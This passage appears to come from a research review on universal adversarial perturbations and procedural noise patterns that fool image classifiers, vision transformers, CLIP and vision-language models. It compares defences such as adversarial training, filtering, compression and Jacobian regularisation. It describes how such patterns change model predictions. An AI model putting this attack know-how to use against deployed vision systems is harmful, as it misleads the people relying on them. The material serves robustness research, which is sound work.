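On all four networks, a single wave changes three to five times as many predictions as random noise with the same budget. This is good evidence that the networks' profiles overlap. It is weaker evidence that the wave would work on an unknown network, because the group chose the wave's frequency using these same four networks.

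The computed perturbations, which come from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, fooled every network more often than the waves did, though the signed wave nearly matched them on GoogLeNet. Their fooling rates are lower than in the original study, at least partly because Tsuzuku and Sato attacked their own versions of the networks.

Results on smaller images show how much the dataset matters. In these tests, the group chose the best noise frequency separately for each network and dataset, and tripled the perturbation budget for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

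| Dataset | Budget | LeNet | Wide ResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 0.4% | 90.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 63.3% | 82.3% | 72.2% | 50.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 83.4% | 93.7% | 95.8% | 72.3% |

The best wave changes 95.8% of VGG's predictions on CIFAR-100 and almost none on MNIST, although VGG uses convolutions in both cases. Wide ResNet is the only network whose predictions change much on MNIST, but random noise also changes 55.8% of them, so that network seems to have been generally unstable.

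Tsuzuku and Sato attribute the greater robustness of LeNet and DenseNet to max-pooling. This explanation is not very convincing, since VGG networks normally use max-pooling too, and VGG-16 was the most sensitive of the four ImageNet networks.

The group's best evidence that architecture affects sensitivity comes from comparing convolutional networks with multilayer perceptrons, which have no convolutions and in which every first-layer unit receives the whole image. When trained on the same small-image datasets, the perceptrons mostly lacked the convolutional networks' sensitive areas and were more resistant to waves. But the perceptrons had only two hidden layers, and such perceptrons usually classify photographs much less accurately, so convolutions were not the only difference.

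### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides the image into square patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers and combines information across patches through a mechanism called attention. ViT-B/16, a common version, has patches 16 pixels wide.

Its first step is still a kind of convolution, because it applies the same weights to every patch. But the stride is 16, so on a 224-pixel image each singular vector can combine up to 256 waves. There is therefore little mathematical reason to expect a single wave to be especially effective. The mathematics instead suggests patterns that fit the patches. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) provides some evidence for this, having found that perturbations computed from transformers clearly line up with the patch boundaries.

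That study also found that perturbations computed from a transformer rarely fool a ResNet, and vice versa. This suggests that the two architectures differ, but each perturbation was made for a specific input and closely followed one network's gradients. A universal texture might transfer better.

Heat maps suggest more similarity between networks. *Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) measured a heat map for ViT-B, a larger relative of the smallest transformers, using the same norm of 15.7 and the same 63 × 63 frequency range as Yin and colleagues. Like ResNet-50, ViT-B was highly sensitive to the higher frequencies in that range, so this kind of sensitivity does not require convolutional layers. The maps do not show whether the two networks also respond alike to finer stripes.

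Other comparisons give no consistent ranking of transformers and convolutional networks. In *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021), a large transformer changed its prediction less often than a large convolutional network as Gaussian noise varied (7.4% against 11.9%). Perturbations computed from the transformer were also generally smoother. But in *SPOOF* (2025), ViT-B/16 was the easiest classifier to fool with meaningless images, and ResNet-50 resisted noise images best. That attack creates whole images that a model confidently labels as objects, so it does not measure the effect of a faint pattern on a photograph.

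A transformer's sensitivity also depends on its training. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on blurred images, which raised its accuracy on new blurred images from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%. Its accuracy on noisy images hardly changed, and fine-tuning on noisy images did not improve its accuracy on blurred ones.

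Blurring mainly removes fine detail, and Yin and colleagues accordingly found that many kinds of blur change the higher frequencies. Gao and colleagues, however, call blur a low-frequency corruption and noise a high-frequency one. Their experiment shows that robustness to one disturbance need not carry over to another, but it doesn't show that low and high frequencies behave independently.

Universal perturbations can also fail on a transformer that is otherwise easy to attack. In *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer*, Song, Luo and colleagues (2026) attacked VGGT, which reconstructs 3D scenes from photographs. On ImageNet photographs, a universal perturbation shifted the reconstruction by 0.556 on their distance measure, barely more than Gaussian noise at 0.505. A perturbation optimised for each scene shifted it by 1.584. VGGT does a different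 task from a classifier, so this is only a reason not to assume that every vision model has a strong universal weakness.

### CLIP-type models

CLIP is a model that learns to match images with their captions. It can classify a photograph by comparing it with short descriptions of the possible labels. It was trained on captioned images from the web rather than ImageNet's labelled images. Some versions use a convolutional image encoder, and others use a transformer.

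*Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) added noise from separate frequency bands and measured how far CLIP's internal representation of the image moved. Low-frequency noise, such as the 0 to 30 band, caused only small shifts, especially with budgets below 4, while middle and high frequencies caused large shifts. If the band limits are in cycles per image, the ImageNet heat maps above fit almost entirely into CLIP's "low" band. The two kinds of result would then concern mostly different frequencies, even though both are described as sensitivity to higher frequencies. A shift in the internal representation also need not change the predicted label.

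CLIP's sensitivity profile can change with training, as a ResNet's can. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) found that the first layer of CLIP models fine-tuned for robustness amplifies low frequencies and suppresses high ones.

Versions of CLIP can have the same training data but different architectures, so comparing them partly tests the two explanations. *One Perturbation is Enough* (2024) computed universal perturbations from one image-text model and tested them on others. The table gives the success rates of attacks on image-caption matching, using the COCO dataset, for an earlier method, ETU, and the paper's method. X-VLM is a separate image-text model.

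| Computed from | Tested on | ETU | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer CLIP | Convolutional CLIP | 67.7% | 64.0% |
| X-VLM | Convolutional CLIP | 28.3% | 52.0% |
| Convolutional CLIP | Transformer CLIP | 17.7% | 41.3% |
| X-VLM | Transformer CLIP | 12.9% | 40.2% |

Common training data can explain at most part of the transfer. In the first two rows, perturbations from the transformer version of CLIP work much better on the convolutional version than those from X-VLM do, which suggests that a common training set helps. But the last two rows show almost no such advantage in the other direction, so the convolutional version may just be easier to attack.

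### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and answers in words. Some of these models are also clearly more sensitive to some frequencies than others. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measured how sensitive two sizes of InternVL3 were to contrast at different frequencies, then added noise of the same average size to one frequency band at a time. Accuracy fell most when the noise was at the frequencies to which the model was most sensitive. This is close to a direct measurement of a sensitivity profile, but both models belong to the same family and may share much of their training.

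*On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) attacked five models from the Qwen and BLIP families. It changed middle frequencies to make captions less informative and high frequencies to alter a model's judgement of whether an image was real. At each step, the attack tried several changes to one image and used the model's answers to choose the most effective. Because the attack chose changes separately for each image and model, the results show that all five models respond to small frequency changes, but not that one fixed pattern would work on many images or on several models.

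A vision-language model may not have a single sensitivity profile. *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter* (2026) reports that the text prompt changes which spatial frequencies the model uses. The paper divides the spectrum into four bands and notes that much of what earlier studies call "high frequency" falls into the middle bands. A comparison between models would therefore have to keep the prompt fixed and give frequencies in cycles per image.

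### Shared data or shared architecture?

The evidence suggests that a network's sensitivity depends on both its architecture and its training. Convolutions make a network easier to disturb with waves, and the perceptrons' resistance supports this. But several convolutional networks are nearly immune on MNIST, so convolutions alone are not enough. The data and the training method help determine which waves cause errors, or whether any do.

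The transformer results make it less likely that convolution alone explains the sensitivity. ResNet-50 and ViT-B have different architectures but similar sensitivity over the range that both heat maps cover, and both were trained on ImageNet. Natural photographs could be the common cause, since fine textures and edges help identify objects and training for accuracy therefore encourages any classifier to use them. Yin and colleagues found that ImageNet models can reach more than 50% accuracy on images with the low frequencies removed, even though people can hardly see what remains.

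This would also explain why CLIP responds strongly to finer detail even though it was not trained on ImageNet's labels. But CLIP's training photographs resemble ImageNet's in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

A better experiment would train several architectures on each of several datasets, using the same training method, and test every network on the same Perlin and Gabor patterns. The patterns should rank in a similar order on a ResNet and a transformer trained on the same images if data matter most, or on two ResNets trained on different images if architecture matters most. Testing the original 1,000 Perlin patterns on an existing ImageNet transformer would be a useful first step and take much less computation.

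## Which defences and training methods reduce the effect?

Some forms of adversarial training make a network almost insensitive to the procedural patterns tested so far, though they usually lower accuracy on clean images. Filtering or compressing images before classification helps much less. Defences also give some evidence about why the patterns work, because removing one kind of sensitivity should help only if the patterns depend on it.

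### Ensemble adversarial training

In adversarial training, a network is trained on perturbed images with their correct labels. In the ensemble version, many of the perturbations come from other, fixed networks. Co and colleagues tested IRv2 before and after ensemble adversarial fine-tuning. The table gives the input-specific evasion rates from the main experiment, which count an image as a success if at least one noise pattern fools the network.

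| Measure | Ordinary IRv2 | Adversarially trained IRv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, top label | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| Random noise, top label | 38.7% | 37.5% |
| Gabor, top label | 81.1% | 72.7% |
| Perlin, top label | 87.0% | 79.4% |
| Gabor, top five | 56.3% | 44.1% |
| Perlin, top five | 66.4% | 53.6% |

Co and colleagues conclude that the training did not significantly diminish the attack. But a defence could help a lot without scoring better on this measure. If training cut the number of patterns that fool the network on an image from 500 to 50 of the 1,000, the image would still count as a failure.

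The benefit is larger for a single pattern. The strong Perlin pattern described earlier fools ordinary IRv2 on at least 47% of the images that network had classified correctly, and the trained copy on at least 32% of the images it had classified correctly. This comparison may overstate the benefit, because the strongest Perlin patterns on ordinary networks have thin bands, while coarse patterns work better on the trained copy.

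### Seven defences on ImageNet

Yan and colleagues measured accuracy under single patterns with a perturbation budget of about 12. They don't report accuracy on clean images, so their Gaussian noise column is the nearest substitute.

| Defence | Gaussian | Gabor | Perlin | Worley, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Inception v3) | 78.0% | 57.9% | 53.4% | 32.3% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 74.1% | 62.4% | 64.7% | 55.9% |
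| Feature denoising | 64.2% | 63.0% | 63.4% | 63.3% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 48.4% | 46.0% | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| JPEG compression | 77.1% | 55.8% | 55.5% | 34.4% |
| Bit-depth reduction | 65.8% | 53.4% | 55.4% | 45.3% |
| Random resizing and padding | 75.1% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 31.9% |
| RandMix | 53.3% | 34.3% | 41.3% | 35.8% |

Feature denoising filters the activations inside the network, and the network's accuracy hardly depends on the noise pattern. The network was also adversarially trained, so the filters may not be the only reason for this stability. Logit pairing, which trains the network to give similar scores to clean and perturbed copies of an image, is nearly as stable but much less accurate.

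Stability comes with lower accuracy under Gaussian noise, where feature denoising is about 14 points less accurate than the undefended network. Ensemble adversarial training loses only 4 points there and does slightly better than feature denoising under Perlin noise. The two defences differ by 7 points under Worley noise.

The last four defences change the image before classification. Bit-depth reduction, which rounds pixel values to fewer levels, helps against Worley noise but lowers accuracy under Gabor noise. JPEG compression and random resizing have little effect.

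### Standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Standard adversarial training computes new perturbations from the network itself throughout training. It looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta;\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where L is the classification loss. The usual method for the inner maximum is projected gradient descent (PGD). It moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that increases the loss, clips the perturbation to the budget and repeats.

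Yan and colleagues tested this method and several others on CIFAR-10, again with a budget of about 12.

| Defence | Gaussian | Gabor | Perlin | Simplex, 4 dimensions | Worley, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-56) | 91.8% | 76.2% | 63.3% | 48.0% | 51.6% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.2% | 85.2% | 85.5% | 86.2% | 86.0% |
| TRADES | 85.1% | 83.1% | 83.0% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| Random self-ensemble | 85.8% | 83.8% | 85.4% | 85.6% | 85.8% |
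| Diversity-promoting ensemble | 93.3% | 82.6% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 69.8% |
| JPEG compression | 88.6% | 66.9% | 56.7% | 41.4% | 43.7% |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness. Random self-ensemble adds random noise inside the network during training and testing, then averages several predictions. Random self-ensemble performs about as well as adversarial training without needing adversarial examples.

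Yan and colleagues conclude that adversarial training and ensembles both work. But the accuracy of the diversity-promoting ensemble, which trains several networks to make different mistakes, drops to 60.8% under Simplex noise. Random self-ensemble therefore probably succeeds more because it trains with internal noise than because it averages predictions.

### Why the two kinds of adversarial training seem to disagree

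The experiments that found near-complete protection on CIFAR-10 and a modest gain on IRv2 used different measures, training attacks, datasets and perturbation budgets (about 12 and 16).

The choice of measure explains part of the gap. Yan and colleagues' single Perlin pattern lowers the accuracy of undefended Inception v3 about 25 points more than Gaussian noise does, but only 9 points more for the network with ensemble adversarial training. By this single-pattern measure, ensemble adversarial training looks reasonably effective. Nobody appears to have tested a network with PGD training on 1,000 Perlin patterns per image, but it would probably look worse by that measure too.

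How well adversarial training protects against Perlin noise also depends on the attack used in training. Every Perlin pattern within the budget is one of the perturbations δ in the formula above. If the inner search always found the δ with the highest loss, the loss under Perlin noise could not exceed the loss that training reduces, at least on the training images. PGD only approximates this maximum, but it computes new perturbations as the network changes. Perturbations generated from fixed networks cover much less of the range of allowed perturbations, and a network can learn to resist them while remaining sensitive to other patterns.

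CIFAR-10 is an easier test in some ways, with ten categories and images only 32 pixels wide, but feature denoising is just as stable on ImageNet. This suggests that the training attack matters more than the dataset. Training one network both ways on the same images would test this.

### Filters and compression

Co and colleagues also retrained Inception v3 with a median filter in front of it. The filter replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbours' values. Across perturbation budgets of 4, 8, 12 and 16, the mean and median universal evasion rates fell by 13.2 to 16.9 percentage points for Perlin noise and by 7.2 to 10.8 points for Gabor noise.

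With the filter, the median Perlin pattern would have an evasion rate of 41% to 45% at a budget of 16, and the median Gabor pattern 38% to 42%. The filter removes most of Perlin noise's advantage over Gabor noise but leaves both well above random noise, which had a rate of 27% without the filter. The larger effect on Perlin noise fits the idea that its thin bands contribute to the errors.

A median filter can leave regular, hard-edged stripes intact. Take a flat grey area with stripes of +ε and −ε, and a window three pixels wide:

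| Stripes | Before filtering | After a median filter | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel wide | +, −, +, − | −, +, −, + | One third as strong, reversed |
| Two pixels wide | +, +, −, − | +, +, −, − | One third as strong |

The median filter reverses the finest stripes without weakening them and leaves the wider ones unchanged. Co and colleagues suspect that the patterns survive the filter because they constantly swing between minimum and maximum. Averaging weakens both kinds of stripes but also blurs the photograph.

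JPEG compression has a similar limitation. It applies the discrete cosine transform to blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rounds the strength of each wave. Vertical stripes with a period of 8 pixels and an amplitude of 12 can give a wave a coefficient of

$$\frac{8}{\sqrt2}\times 12\approx 68.$$

At a quality setting of 50, the standard brightness table rounds this coefficient to the nearest multiple of 10, giving 70. The stripes remain almost unchanged, even though this setting visibly degrades many photographs.

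Yan and colleagues report that Gaussian, bilateral and median filters were ineffective as defences on ImageNet. They suggest that networks with many categories are harder to defend, but retraining may better explain why their result differs from Co and colleagues' result. Their ImageNet networks were pre-trained and had not learned to classify filtered images.

Retraining is not always necessary. On CIFAR-10, a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels of similar brightness, needed no additional training and gave VGG-19 an accuracy of about 86% under each of the five Simplex and Worley patterns. Under Worley noise with 100 points, VGG-19's accuracy was 68.7% without a filter and 87.3% with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct images.

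A similar defence recovered little of an object detector's lost performance. Song and colleagues passed images with Perlin noise through a small autoencoder before giving them to YOLOv5. The autoencoder halves the image's resolution and then restores its size.

| Images | mAP, all thresholds | mAP, overlap 0.5 | mAP, overlap 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.289 | 0.486 | 0.300 |
| Perlin noise | 0.164 | 0.278 | 0.168 |
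| Perlin noise, then autoencoder | 0.170 | 0.308 | 0.160 |

The autoencoder defence recovered about 5% of the lost mAP overall and 14% at the looser threshold, but made precise boxes slightly worse. Song and colleagues attribute this to lost detail. The defence was probably also weak because they trained the autoencoder only on clean images, so it never had to learn to separate noise from content. They did not test clean images passed through the autoencoder, which would show how much damage the defence does by itself.

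### Making the network less sensitive

Yan and colleagues attribute the success of adversarial training to a "gradient penalty", meaning that the network learns to react less strongly to small changes. Jacobian regularisation aims for this directly. It adds the squared size of the network's Jacobian to the training loss:

$$L(\theta;x,y)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|J(x)\|_F^2.$$

Here J(x) is the Jacobian of the output scores, ‖J(x)‖²_F is the sum of its squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The singular vector attack looks for one perturbation that a Jacobian amplifies on many images, so shrinking the Jacobian should make universal attacks harder.

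A short calculation shows why. Suppose that the network's top score leads every other score by at least m on each of b images. If the network responds linearly to a small perturbation v, the label can change only if ‖J(x)v‖₂ is at least m/√2. Since ‖J(x)v‖₂ is at most ‖J(x)‖_F ‖v‖₂, the share of labels that v can change is at most

$$\frac{2\|v\|_2^2}{m^2}\cdot\frac1b\sum_{j=1}^{b}\|J(x_j)\|_F^2.$$

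Halving the average squared size of the Jacobian therefore halves this limit for every v, including patterns not used in training. The limit is often far above the real rate, and it holds only while the linear approximation does. The penalty alone could also shrink all the scores together, reducing the lead m, but the classification loss counteracts this because it decreases as the lead grows.

In *Jacobian Regularization for Mitigating Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), Kenneth Co, David Martinez Rego and Emil Lupu derived upper limits on the success of universal perturbations from the size of the Jacobian. They found that Jacobian regularisation increased robustness to them by up to four times while maintaining performance on clean images.

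*Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (2019) found that Jacobian regularisation also helped against white noise, and that combining it with adversarial training improved robustness further. *Jacobian ensembles improve robustness trade-offs to adversarial attacks*, a later study by Co, Martinez-Rego and colleagues, combined the regularisation with ensembles to ease the trade-off between robustness and accuracy.

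In *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2019) replaced up to three of a network's first convolutional layers with layers whose filters are always Gabor kernels. This improved robustness to gradient-based attacks on small-image datasets such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which suggests that Gabor-shaped filters alone do not make networks fragile.

The gain of the filters may matter more than their shape. Pérez and colleagues derived an upper bound on how much a Gabor filter can amplify any input. For a round 3 × 3 filter aligned with the pixel grid, the bound is

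$$\left(1+2e^{-\sigma^2}\right)^2,$$

where a larger σ makes the kernel narrower. The bound is 6.5 for σ = 0.5 and 1.07 for σ = 2. An additional training penalty pushes σ upwards, until the filter is close to a single point that amplifies all frequencies equally. This further improved robustness, in some networks by almost 18 percentage points at a budget of 8. Testing these networks with Gabor noise would be a more direct check of the low-level-feature explanation.

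### Does texture bias explain the errors?

According to the texture-bias hypothesis of Robert Geirhos and colleagues, ImageNet classifiers recognise objects mainly by texture, whereas people rely more on shape. The tests on object detectors did not rule out that procedural noise works by obscuring an object's texture. If so, training a network to use shape should reduce the effect.

Geirhos and colleagues created the Stylized-ImageNet training set by replacing the textures in photographs with unrelated ones while keeping the overall shapes. *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models* (2019), also from Co's group, attacked ResNet-50 networks trained on either ImageNet or Stylized-ImageNet. It computed a universal perturbation from each network, using all 50,000 validation images and a budget of 10.

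| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 7.5% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 7.7% |
| Both | 74.6% | 8.3% |
| Ensemble of all three networks | 76.0% | 20.4% |

Shape training gave almost no protection. Universal perturbations made each of the three networks misclassify at least 87% of the images it had classified correctly, so texture bias cannot be necessary for a universal attack to succeed. The ensemble, which averages the three networks' probabilities, appeared more robust, but the study tested it only with perturbations made for its individual members. An attacker could instead compute a perturbation for all three together.

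Shape training changed which perturbations worked. The network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet was the most resistant to perturbations computed from the other networks. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, a network trained on both ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet responded almost the same way as the network trained only on ImageNet. All of these networks have the same architecture, so this is good evidence that training data help determine which patterns a network is sensitive to.

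The study did not test Perlin or Gabor noise. These patterns are not computed from the target network either, so the network trained on Stylized-ImageNet might resist them better than an ordinary one. Texture could still contribute to their effect, even though it does not explain universal perturbations in general.

Studies of shape training against other attacks have had mixed results. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) found that training on both datasets improved accuracy under input-specific PGD attacks. Gavrikov (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization*, notes that adversarial training and shape bias are correlated, but that more shape bias does not seem to be a cure. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) found that hidden units in adversarially trained networks mostly detect low-level features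 and are not strongly biased towards either shape or texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the texture-bias hypothesis itself, as its title indicates.

### Does training on one noise protect against another?

The simplest defence would be to add Perlin noise to the training images. Co and colleagues doubt that this approach scales, because training against every type of attack would take too much computation on a dataset like ImageNet. They prefer defences that reduce sensitivity in general.

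Results for other disturbances also suggest that the protection would be narrow. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Daniel Kang and colleagues (2019) turned Gabor noise into a white-box attack by using gradients to choose the underlying random noise. They included it in a set of attacks meant to test defences on distortions they weren't designed for, and found that adversarial training on one or several types of distortion did not make networks robust to types left out of training. Mintun and colleagues included Perlin noise in their benchmark for a similar reason.

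Neither study separately tests whether training on one procedural noise protects against another. Perlin and Gabor noise mostly fool a network on the same images, so training on one might help against the other. But the original experiments used mostly thin Perlin bands and broad Gabor stripes, and a network could learn to ignore one without ignoring the other. A useful test would train a network on Perlin noise alone and measure its errors on images with Gabor stripes of various widths.

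Procedural noise can reveal a weakness with little compute, but passing this test does not guarantee resistance to other, stronger universal perturbations. Feature denoising kept accuracy at about 63% under every procedural pattern that Yan and colleagues tried, but at only 43% to 48% under five perturbations computed from GoogLeNet or VGG-19. They do not explain this gap, which is surprising for such a stable network.
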